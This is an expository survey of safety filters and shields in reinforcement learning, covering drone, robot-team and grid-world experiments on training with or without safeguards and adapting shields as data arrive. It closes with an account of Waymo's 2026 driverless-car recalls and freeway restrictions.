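In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the penalty for the filter's corrections. A simulated Crazyflie drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, and the maximum return was 250. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking a constraint. They trained PPO policies with a predictive safety filter, started every episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan, and subtracted $w$ times the squared correction from the reward. They compared these policies with others trained without a filter, some of them with a fixed penalty for each constraint violation.

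| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, override weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, override weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, override weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, override weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

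At a weight of 1, the policy was the best in the table with its filter but nearly useless without it. At a weight of 10, it flew equally well on average with and without the filter, though its return with the filter on was about 3 points lower than at a weight of 1. Some flights were still bad, as the standard deviation was 50 without the filter and 14 with it. Raising the weight to 100 reduced the variation but lowered the return by another 8 points. Filtered training had a small share of violations because the researchers softened the constraints so that the filter's optimization always had a solution.

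Equal returns did not mean equal safety, because the reward measured only how closely the drone followed the path. Part of the path lay outside the permitted region, so a drone could collect a high return by leaving the region. No policy broke a constraint in tests with the filter on, but policies from every training method did when it was off. Larger penalties led to fewer of these violations.

The researchers also trained policies in a more detailed simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie with the filter on, five times per setting. The maximum return was 375. Policies trained with the filter and an override weight of 1 averaged 316, compared with 264 for training with neither filter nor penalty. A policy trained without the filter but with a violation penalty of 1 reached 312, so the penalty alone gave most of the improvement on the real drone. Filtering had a clearer benefit during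 training, where violations occurred in 6.3% of steps with an override weight of 1, compared with 14.3% with the violation penalty alone and 47.7% with neither. Larger override weights also made the commands smoother, which reduced chattering.

The table also shows the opposite mismatch. Policies trained without the filter lost 8 to 22 points when the researchers added it, because they had never learned to act under its corrections. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, report the same problem in robots that learn manipulation from demonstrations. External safety mechanisms alter actions in ways that never occurred in training, which makes the robot's behaviour unpredictable. Their filter keeps the motion consistent with the training data and achieved up to 68% more task success than reactive methods such as barrier filters.

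### Two ways to score a policy

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a safeguard where possible, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend training with one and never removing it. They disagree mostly because the first group ranked training methods by how well the policy performed alone, and the second by how well it performed with the filter.

One group ranked policies by their performance with the safeguard on and the other with it off, and each group's data would support the other's ranking if scored the other way. In the two-dimensional docking task that produced the largest drop, training without an override penalty gave a higher success rate than training with one when the safeguard was on (92% against 73%), but a lower rate when it was off (34% against 46%). In the drone study, the two policies with the highest returns under the filter, at weights of 1 and 0.1,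 were by far the worst without it. An engineer therefore has to decide whether the safeguard will be present in use before choosing between the two recommendations.

### Phasing out a shield

Some engineers want to remove the safeguard eventually. Carr, Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. A shield may be stricter than the task requires, for instance if it forbids states that are unfortunate but not dangerous. The finished network may also be easier to verify formally if the analysis does not have to include the shield.

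They trained policies on six grid tasks in which the controller could not observe everything relevant, such as the position of another robot. In two of the four settings, the shield ran for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. They then switched it off at once in one setting, and in the other applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, counting at most one per episode.

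| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

After the sudden switch, the policy had never experienced the result of a forbidden action, so it had to learn from many failures. In the gradual version, the shield still protected most of the policy's choices, but the policy occasionally took a forbidden action without it and lost reward. This taught the policy the result of forbidden actions, but it took 27 violations. An override penalty is meant to teach the same lesson without any violations, so it is the better choice if each one could destroy a machine.

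The policies whose shields were phased out still depended partly on the model behind the shield. In the experiments that compared rewards after removal, a program used that model to compute a list of the states the policy might currently be in, and the policy received this list as an additional input. The program therefore has to keep running after the shield is gone.

### Building the filter into the policy

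The reason to remove a filter is stronger for teams of robots. To prevent collisions, a central filter needs the position and proposed command of every robot and a constraint for every pair, which means 190 constraints for twenty robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that each correction for a team of twenty took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available. Their policy, which runs separately on each robot and uses only what that robot senses, took 0.6 milliseconds.

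Policies trained with soft actor-critic and the filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was simply removed. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to action aliasing, which let the critic overrate unsafe proposed actions. They also note that the filter keeps robots apart during training, so the policy never sees the near-collisions from which it will later have to recover alone.

Their method addresses both problems. The critic rates only the safe actions that the robots carried out, so it never has to estimate the value of an unsafe proposal. The researchers also generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, use the filter to compute the correct commands, and train the policy to copy them without any robot having to enter those states.

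They prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can go wrong. Suppose a robot controls its speed directly, and the policy never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than $\bar\nu$. Then the margin satisfies

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

for as long as the robot runs. At $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a policy that exceeds the limit by at most 5 centimetres per second can take the robot at most 10 centimetres past the line. The error does not build up, because the limit drops below zero once the robot has crossed, and a small excess then leaves it backing away. An engineer who puts the line more than 10 centimetres from the wall has ruled out a collision, provided that the 5-centimetre figure holds everywhere the robot goes. To turn the average error in training into a bound on the chance of a collision, the proof has to assume that the training states cover the states met in use.

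In simulation, policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with one or three robots. Policies that received the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting. An earlier method for removing filters, CBF-RL, had collisions in up to 44% of episodes with local sensing. A policy trained with three robots also ran on teams of up to twenty, and had no collisions in teams of up to eight. The researchers flew up to five real Crazyflies without a filter.

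### Training a policy for a permanent filter

Other work in 2026 does the opposite and trains the policy to rely on a filter that will always be present. The theorem of Oh and colleagues supports this approach, because with a perfect filter the policy can still achieve the best safe return whatever it proposes in dangerous states. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how dangerous the policy is without the filter.

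FAITH, the humanoid system of Zhang and colleagues, uses a learned filter and no override penalty. They tested the value of joint training on a simulated car that had to circle fast within boundaries. The policy trained with its filter had a return of 19.2 and no violations. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of runs had a violation. A new policy trained with the finished filter had a return of 18.5 and no violations, so the filter was reusable as long as each policy trained with it.

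Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied competition between four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the line at the opponent's end of a small field, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacked and the other defended. Their method, S2C, trains policies with a learned filter and keeps the same filter in the matches. They compared it with four methods that train for safety without a filter, and then added the filter to the finished policies from those four methods.

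| Training method | Symmetric game: wins as trained | Symmetric game: wins with filter added | Asymmetric game: wins as trained | Asymmetric game: wins with filter added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Violation penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
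| S2C | 76.5% (with filter) | – | 77.5% (with filter) | – |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised the share of matches without a violation by up to 22 percentage points but changed win rates little. In the asymmetric game, win rates fell by 10 to 22 points for three of the four methods. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter overrode them often. S2C policies had learned to "cooperate with the filter", choosing tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides. On a real robot playing against a person, S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 trials in each role. The best alternative succeeded in 5 as attacker and 6 as defender, a small difference for so few trials.

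These experiments show that a policy should train with the filter it will use. They don't measure whether the policy comes to depend on that filter, because S2C never played without its filter. Even with the filter, 10% of S2C's symmetric matches included a violation.

### Permanent or removable

Engineers have reason to keep a safeguard permanently because they lose its safety proof when they remove it. In the drone study, even heavily penalised policies broke constraints when they flew without a safeguard. But a safeguard also takes resources to run, can be too cautious and may itself fail, which are reasons to make it removable.

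An engineer can also train a policy to need its safeguard as little as possible and then keep the safeguard. If it is out of action on a share $q$ of runs, the overall risk of a crash is

$$q\,R_{\text{off}} + (1 - q)\,R_{\text{on}},$$

where $R_{\text{off}}$ and $R_{\text{on}}$ are the risks without and with it. Suppose a drone's safeguard is out of action on one flight in 1,000, and the risk with it on is 0.01%.

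| Policy | Risk without safeguard | Crashes per 100,000 flights, safeguard kept | Crashes per 100,000 flights, safeguard removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent | 98% | 108 | 98,000 |
| Mostly independent | 1% | 11 | 1,000 |

With these invented numbers, reducing dependence prevents nine-tenths of the crashes that remain with the safeguard in place, and removing the safeguard from the better policy multiplies its crashes by about 90. In the drone study, an override penalty with a weight of 10 achieved much of this independence and reduced the return by less than 2%. Such a penalty is therefore worth trying even if engineers never intend to remove the safeguard. It may reduce the return more in tasks where the best safe behaviour runs along a limit, as in Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task.

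Removing the safeguard makes more sense when keeping it is impractical, as with a central filter for a large team of robots. Engineers then need evidence about the policy's safety violations as well as its return. To be 95% confident that its collision risk is below 0.1% per run, they need about 3,000 collision-free runs with the safeguard off, in the conditions where they will use the policy.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train policies for the same task with no safeguard, with a permanent one and with one that is phased out, each at several penalty weights. They would then have to report each policy's return and violations with the safeguard on and off. They should also switch the safeguard off partway through a run. A filter often lets a machine work close to its limits, so if the filter fails, the policy may have to control a fast-moving machine at the edge of the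 safe set, a state it would not have reached alone. A test that starts from rest with the safeguard already off may never put the policy in that state.

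## Whether restrictions should tighten or loosen as data arrive

Every safeguard depends on a model that may be wrong, and running the machine produces data that can correct the model. Engineers therefore have to decide how much the safeguard should allow before they have those data, and how to change it as the data arrive.

### Starting strict or starting permissive

A strict start allows only actions that engineers already know to be safe and adds others as evidence accumulates. It works best when a failure cannot be undone and the machine can do something useful while it waits for evidence. If the delivery drone's operator accepts a 5% risk per flight but has no data on the wind, the drone can fly the detour, which returns 10 points. The middle route would have returned 11.4, so the drone gives up 1.4 points per flight during the delay. A strict start is impossible if no useful action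 is known to be safe. Without the detour, the drone would stay on the ground and collect no data.

A permissive start allows every action that the data have not shown to be dangerous, and removes actions after crashes or near misses. It works best in a simulator, or where near misses are much more common than failures. If gusts push a drone close to a wall ten times for every crash, 100 flights produce about as many near misses as 1,000 flights produce crashes. However, near misses give no information about a hazard that comes without warning, such as a sudden battery failure. A permissive start is not an option where even the first failure is unacceptable, as with drug doses for a patient.

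### Computing a shield from counts

The two strategies differ in how they treat an action with few data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares them in a setting where engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. The procedure has five steps:

1. Count how often each action in each state has led to each next state.
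2. Turn the counts into an estimate, or an interval, for each transition probability.
3. Compute the lowest achievable risk over the next $h$ steps, as for an ordinary probabilistic shield.
4. Allow the actions whose risk is within the threshold or, if there are none, those within a small margin of the safest.
5. Train the policy under this shield for a set number of episodes, then repeat with the larger counts.

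With intervals, step 3 has a range of probabilities to choose from. A robust shield takes the worst of them:

$$q_h(s,a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, x_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities consistent with the intervals and $x_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest achievable risk from the next state. An optimistic shield replaces the maximum with a minimum. The robust shield therefore starts strict and the optimistic one starts permissive.

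The choice of estimate determines how quickly a robust shield relaxes. The simplest is a smoothed frequency, $(k + w - 1)/(N + m(w-1))$, for an outcome seen $k$ times in $N$ trials with $m$ possible outcomes. The weight $w$ pulls the estimate toward equal probabilities. A second method starts with a wide interval and narrows it as data arrive, giving the starting interval the weight of 10 trials. Neither method guarantees an interval that contains the true probability. Hoeffding intervals, which the offline shield described earlier also uses, guarantee this with a chosen confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the same guarantee and are narrower for rare events.

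The table applies all four to an exposed cell where 3% of flights crash, with $w = 10$ and 99% confidence for the last two columns.

| Flights through the cell | Crashes | Smoothed frequency | Upper end, narrowing interval | Upper end, Clopper–Pearson | Upper end, Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3 | 10.2% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 8.1% |
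| 10,000 | 300 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.6% |

With a 5% threshold, the first three methods open the middle route by the thousandth flight, while the Hoeffding interval keeps it closed until about the 6,600th. An optimistic shield opens every route at the start. With the narrowing interval, it closes a route if the first crash comes within nine flights, so it would almost certainly close the canyon, where 40% of flights crash, after losing one drone.

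### The data that a strict shield prevents

A robust shield can create the deadlock described earlier, in which a blocked cell yields no data that could reopen it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that this happens because the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data.

If the cell is harmless, the operator can break the deadlock with 104 flights and no crashes, which is enough to bring the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval below 5%. If the true risk is 3%, the operator may need close to 1,000 flights and lose about 30 drones. The operator does not know in advance which case applies.

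The paper's solution is to let the policy bypass the shield on 5% of steps and take a random action from the full list. Over 100 steps, the policy is 99.4% likely to take at least one unshielded step. When the researchers limited random actions to those the shield allowed, the policy stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test tasks it missed better routes.

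The tasks were simulations with 202 to 2,000 states, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. The shield allowed a 5% risk over 100 steps and updated every 1,000 episodes. In most tasks, training with this shield produced about as many violations as training with a shield given the true probabilities.

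Having to estimate the probabilities still lowered return. In one task, the policy collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy scored 30.4 but failed in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it scored 19.9 and failed in 4.5%, and with one that used estimated probabilities, it scored 8.3 and failed in 3.9%.

Before the first update, every action looked too dangerous, so the shield mostly used its fallback, which allowed any action about as safe as the safest. This rule blocks very little when all actions look equally bad, so the shield did not simply start strict and relax. The first update changed the shield substantially, and return dropped in three of the tasks before the policy adapted.

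A strict shield could even make the final policy less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The policy had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because it had more data there and rated it safer than less explored routes. Optimistic shields let the policy explore more routes.

The researchers also varied how often they updated the shield. Each cell gives the final policy's return and its chance of failure.

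| Episodes between updates | Passing a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Gravity well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | −10.7, 9.7% | 78.7, 5.4% | −2.3, 0.0% |
| 500 | −10.5, 11.0% | 84.8, 4.1% | 3.0, 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.3, 4.5% | 57.1, 3.6% | 8.3, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.1, 4.0% | 57.9, 3.6% | 12.9, 8.2% |

No update interval was best everywhere. Frequent updates made the policy both less safe and less successful near the predator, but safe and almost useless at the gravity well.

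### Guarding against every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the deadlock by first collecting data on every action in every state from a simulator, where a crash does no damage. This suits engineers who have an accurate simulator, but those who can learn the probabilities only from the real machine still face the deadlock.

This shield treats the uncertainty as a game in which the policy chooses actions and an adversary chooses the worst probabilities within the intervals. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk for the whole run. At each step, the policy assigns a new budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these new budgets may not exceed the current budget.

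Suppose the drone has a 4% risk budget and flies the route with an exit between its two exposed cells. After 10,000 flights, the worst plausible risk per cell is 3.5%. Crossing the first cell leaves a budget of $(0.04 - 0.035)/0.965 = 0.52\%$. The drone may then cross the second cell on at most 15% of flights and must take the exit on the rest.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield keeps to the risk limit. The shield also approaches the least restrictive one possible as the intervals narrow. For a task whose total return lies between $-B$ and $B$, and with an exact calculation of the worst-case risk, restriction costs at most

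$$2B\,\frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest error in the learned probabilities, $H$ is a limit on the expected length of a run before its safety is settled, and $\kappa$ is how far the safest policy stays below the risk limit in the worst case. With $H = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.03$, an error of 0.003 allows a loss of $B$, half the full range of returns, while an error of 0.0001 allows a loss of about 6% of $B$.

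With too few samples, no such shield exists. If the detour closed after 1,000 flights, the safest remaining route would have a worst plausible risk of 4.7%, which exceeds the 4% budget. If engineers also do not know which transitions are possible, no number of flights can prove that an unseen one never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

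The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state and three training runs per setting. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever there were enough data to build them, and their return rose toward that of a shield with the true probabilities as the data increased. Shields built from raw frequencies often had higher returns with few samples but frequently missed the safety level. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails 10% of the time has a 21% chance of completing all 15 without a failure.

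### A risk budget with a learned critic

Counting transitions is impractical for a robot with continuous states. *ProSh* keeps the risk budget but replaces the counts with a critic that estimates the least future harm possible after each action. If the policy's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to meet it. If a drone's policy planned to cross both exposed cells, at a risk of 5.91%, the drone would have to take the detour on 32% of flights to meet a 4% budget.

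The critic has no interval to show how wrong it may be, and its errors weaken the guarantee. By the paper's main theorem, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to $2\Delta/(1 - \gamma_c)$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error and $\gamma_c$ is the discount on future costs. To guarantee a limit of 10 with $\gamma_c = 0.99$, engineers would have to start with a budget of 8 if the largest error were 0.01, and a budget of zero if it were 0.05. They could raise the starting budget as the critic improves, but they cannot measure $\Delta$ directly because the true minimum cost is unknown. The published algorithm uses a fixed margin, and the paper leaves an adaptive one to future work.

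The researchers compared the method with five others on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. On two running tasks, it stayed under the cost limit throughout training. On two circling tasks, it stayed under the limit after a short initial period, while CPO and FOCOPS, the two algorithms with comparable or slightly higher rewards, exceeded it. On two tasks that required reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a safety budget, was safer on those two tasks but earned almost no reward.

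### Growing a safe set and certifying it

When engineers use the same data to find new safe actions and to approve them, they tend to approve actions that looked safe by luck. Suppose 20 untested routes each have a 10% crash risk per flight, and the operator flies each route 30 times. The chance that a particular route has no crashes is 4.2%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is 58%. If the operator picks that route and flies it another 30 times, the chance of no crashes is again only 4.2%.

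Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build this second test into their method for growing a safe set. Each set contains states from which some policy can keep the machine inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. The method describes each state and action by a list of known features and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Data from one state therefore inform estimates for similar states, including some the machine has not visited. The method subtracts a penalty from the estimated chance of staying safe, and this penalty is larger where data are scarce.

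The machine starts with a small safe set supplied by engineers. Data gathered under the current shield produce a tentative larger set, and a fresh dataset then tests whether every state in it still qualifies. If so, the larger set replaces the old one, and the shield takes its list of safe actions from the calculation on the fresh data. The guarantee requires independent data for each test, so engineers need either a new batch for every enlargement or a statistical correction for reusing data.

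Keeping the approval data independent of the growth data also limits how designers can protect the test runs. The policy that collects the approval data must be fixed in advance and cannot depend on the current shield, because the growth data shaped that shield. The original small set could protect these runs, but the runs would then provide less evidence about the states that the enlargement adds.

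Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of mountain car in which the car could leave the permitted range. They ran two learning algorithms 30 times each: DQN, which estimates returns with a neural network, and SARSA, which uses a linear formula.

| Algorithm | Runs with no violation: unshielded | Runs with no violation: shielded | Runs that reached the goal: unshielded | Runs that reached the goal: shielded |
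| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The gain in safety is clear, but the changes in goal-reaching are small enough to be due to chance. The paper describes the results in terms of candidate sets, without mentioning the approval step, so they mainly support the method for proposing sets.

### Widening the limits as the backup policy improves

A shield can also loosen because the machine has become better at escaping danger. Like Recovery RL, *RECREG* trains a task policy and a separate backup policy. It allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a threshold.

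Suppose the threshold is 4% and the drone is about to enter the first exposed cell of the route with an exit. If a half-trained backup policy takes the exit only half the time, the risk is $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.5 \times 0.03 = 4.5\%$, and the shield blocks the cell. Once the backup policy always takes the exit, the risk falls to 3% and the shield lets the drone enter, even though the wind is the same. Recovery RL could keep blocking the cell as long as the task policy tended to ignore the exit.

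The first version of the method is given the probabilities, the second estimates them, and the third learns the risks directly. Only the first guarantees safety from the start of training. The proof for the second requires each action to have been tried a minimum number of times in each state. On a map with 100 cells, four actions and a 20-step horizon, estimating the risk to within one percentage point would take more than 100 million trials of each action in each state.

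The table gives return and the share of safe episodes at the end of training on four small tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Required safety | Q-learning | Q-learning with a penalty | Shield with estimated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 96% | −0.02, 0% | −22.3, 97.5% | −22.9, 98.5% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 0.30, 36.8% | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 99.8% |
| Bridge crossing, second version | 99% | 0.99, 98.6% | 0.41, 98.5% | 0.68, 98.5% |
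| Colour world | 95% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 99.8% | 0.71, 98.0% |

The shield met the requirement on three of the four tasks and just missed it on the fourth. A penalty did about as well as the shield or better on three of the four. These figures cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they omit violations early in training, when a shield should have its main advantage.

A neural-network version learned three Safety Gym tasks from camera images. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a safeguard, it cut the violation rate by a factor of 9 to 23, but its return was 22% to 62% lower. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, it had fewer violations and a higher average return.

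### Why a changing shield undermines convergence proofs

Oh and colleagues' convergence proof, described earlier, requires a filter that never changes. If the filter changes, the same action has different results, and the policy's past experience no longer matches its environment.

Suppose a strict shield replaces the middle route with the detour for the first 1,000 flights, and the policy learns that proposing the middle route returns 10 points. The shield then opens the route, and the true value rises to 11.4. If the algorithm averages all its experience, it needs another 13,000 proposals to bring its estimate within 0.1 of the new value. An algorithm that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result needs 26, but if results are random, its estimate keeps fluctuating. Standard convergence proofs require step sizes that shrink over time, which makes each later change to the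 shield slower to learn.

If the shield keeps changing, training has no fixed target to converge to. *RECREG* argues that the shield eventually stops making mistakes, after which it is effectively fixed and the usual convergence proof applies. When the shield blocks a proposal, the algorithm records a value of zero for it, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it without having to try it.

This argument assumes that the controller tries every action in every state infinitely often, so that the risk estimates become correct. But a working shield stops the controller from trying the actions it blocks, which creates the same deadlock as with the robust shield. Another difficulty is that if an action's true risk equals the threshold, its estimated risk may keep crossing the threshold.

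Engineers can hold the shield fixed between updates and let the policy adapt to each version, as in the experiments that updated the shield every 1,000 episodes. This keeps the policy's environment stable between updates, but it does not guarantee that the whole sequence converges.

### When the true state is hidden

A controller often cannot observe its exact state. Each state it could be in may have a safe action, even if no single action is safe in all of them. Suppose a drone in fog is next to a building but cannot detect which side the building is on. The drone must steer away from the building, which it could do safely with full visibility, but in fog a turn either way could cause a collision. The shield must therefore keep the drone out of this situation unless the drone can hover or turn back.

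*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes a shield that tracks every state the controller could be in. After each action, the shield adds all the states that could follow and removes those that the new observation rules out. It allows an action only if the controller can still guarantee safety from every remaining state. The limits therefore change within a single run. For example, they tighten as a drone flies through fog and loosen when it recognises a landmark.

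The calculation requires the set of possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. Including a transition in the model that never happens only makes the shield stricter than necessary, whereas the guarantee fails if the model omits one that does happen.

The number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states, so a map of 64 cells has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets. Carr and colleagues divide the task into parts and compute a shield for each. Each shield includes the states just across the part's borders so that the drone can pass safely from one part to the next. Four parts of 16 cells have about 260,000 sets in total, not counting the border cells. The researchers report that this made shields possible for environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could handle.

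This shield ignores probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million position the same as a likely one. More flights loosen its restrictions only if they help engineers show that a transition in the model is impossible, but a better sensor can loosen them immediately.

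## Driverless cars restricted after deployment

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, restricted its cars' use of freeways in April, May and November 2026. After each of the first two restrictions, some of its cars again drove into road works. Such changes are unusually public because American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo's reports describe what the cars did wrong and what the company changed. A driverless car's software combines neural networks with other programs, and the reports do not specify whether Waymo's engineers retrained a network or added a rule around it.

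| Reported | Fault | Cars | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | New software |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | 3,791 | Fewer roads and weather conditions |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | No freeways, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeways |
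| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software |

### Software recalls

A software recall replaces the program that drives the car, usually without a visit to a garage. The updated car should behave differently in the same situations. A company may file the recall long after the repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo disclosed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. It had finished updating the fleet more than four months before filing the report. Waymo judged that the update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gave no collision rate from before or after the update.

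The school-bus fault began with a software update in August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already designed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights would sometimes drive on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way. The fleet received 12 citations for this. In November 2025, Waymo installed a remedy that gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

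Violations continued. Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News, and Talk 1370 reported another on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

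At least one of the later violations had a different cause from the one the November update corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

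### Operating domains

A company can also narrow the car's operating domain, the roads and conditions in which the car may drive itself. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026, after an empty car detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described new weather controls and map changes that kept cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. The company was still developing a final remedy.

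A narrower domain is like the drone operator's shorter list of routes, because the car does not have to handle a flooded road well if it never drives on one. A software recall is closer to policy repair, because the car can still take the dangerous action and the new version is only supposed to choose it less often.

Restricting a driverless car's operating domain differs from restricting its action set, because a shield checks every action against a model of what could follow, while an operating domain depends largely on maps and forecasts. On 20 May, a Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on National Weather Service alerts, and The Next Web reports that the flooding started before any alert had been issued, so the restriction was not in force where it was needed.

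A shield computed from a correct model also leaves the controller a safe action in every state it can reach, but a car outside its operating domain may not have one. The NTSB notes that a car with Waymo's level of automation should manage its own failures and stop safely, but a car in a live freeway lane or a rising flood may have nowhere safe to stop.

When driverless cars are barred from freeways, a passenger may still make the trip on city streets, passing more junctions and pedestrians. The restriction removes the freeway risk but adds some street risk, so the total risk could rise or fall.

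### The freeway restrictions of 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By the following November, it had begun offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. They had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard.

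Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA called this a change to the scope of operations while Waymo developed a software fix. The new software, which Waymo started installing on 16 June, was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides for passengers from late July.

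Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a software update meant to reduce such incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

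The date of the three-car incident determines whether the latest update had failed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts it on 5 November, before the update. The recall documents put it on 9 November, after the update. The later date also fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which on 17 November placed the incident in the previous week.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. The department will lift its order when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

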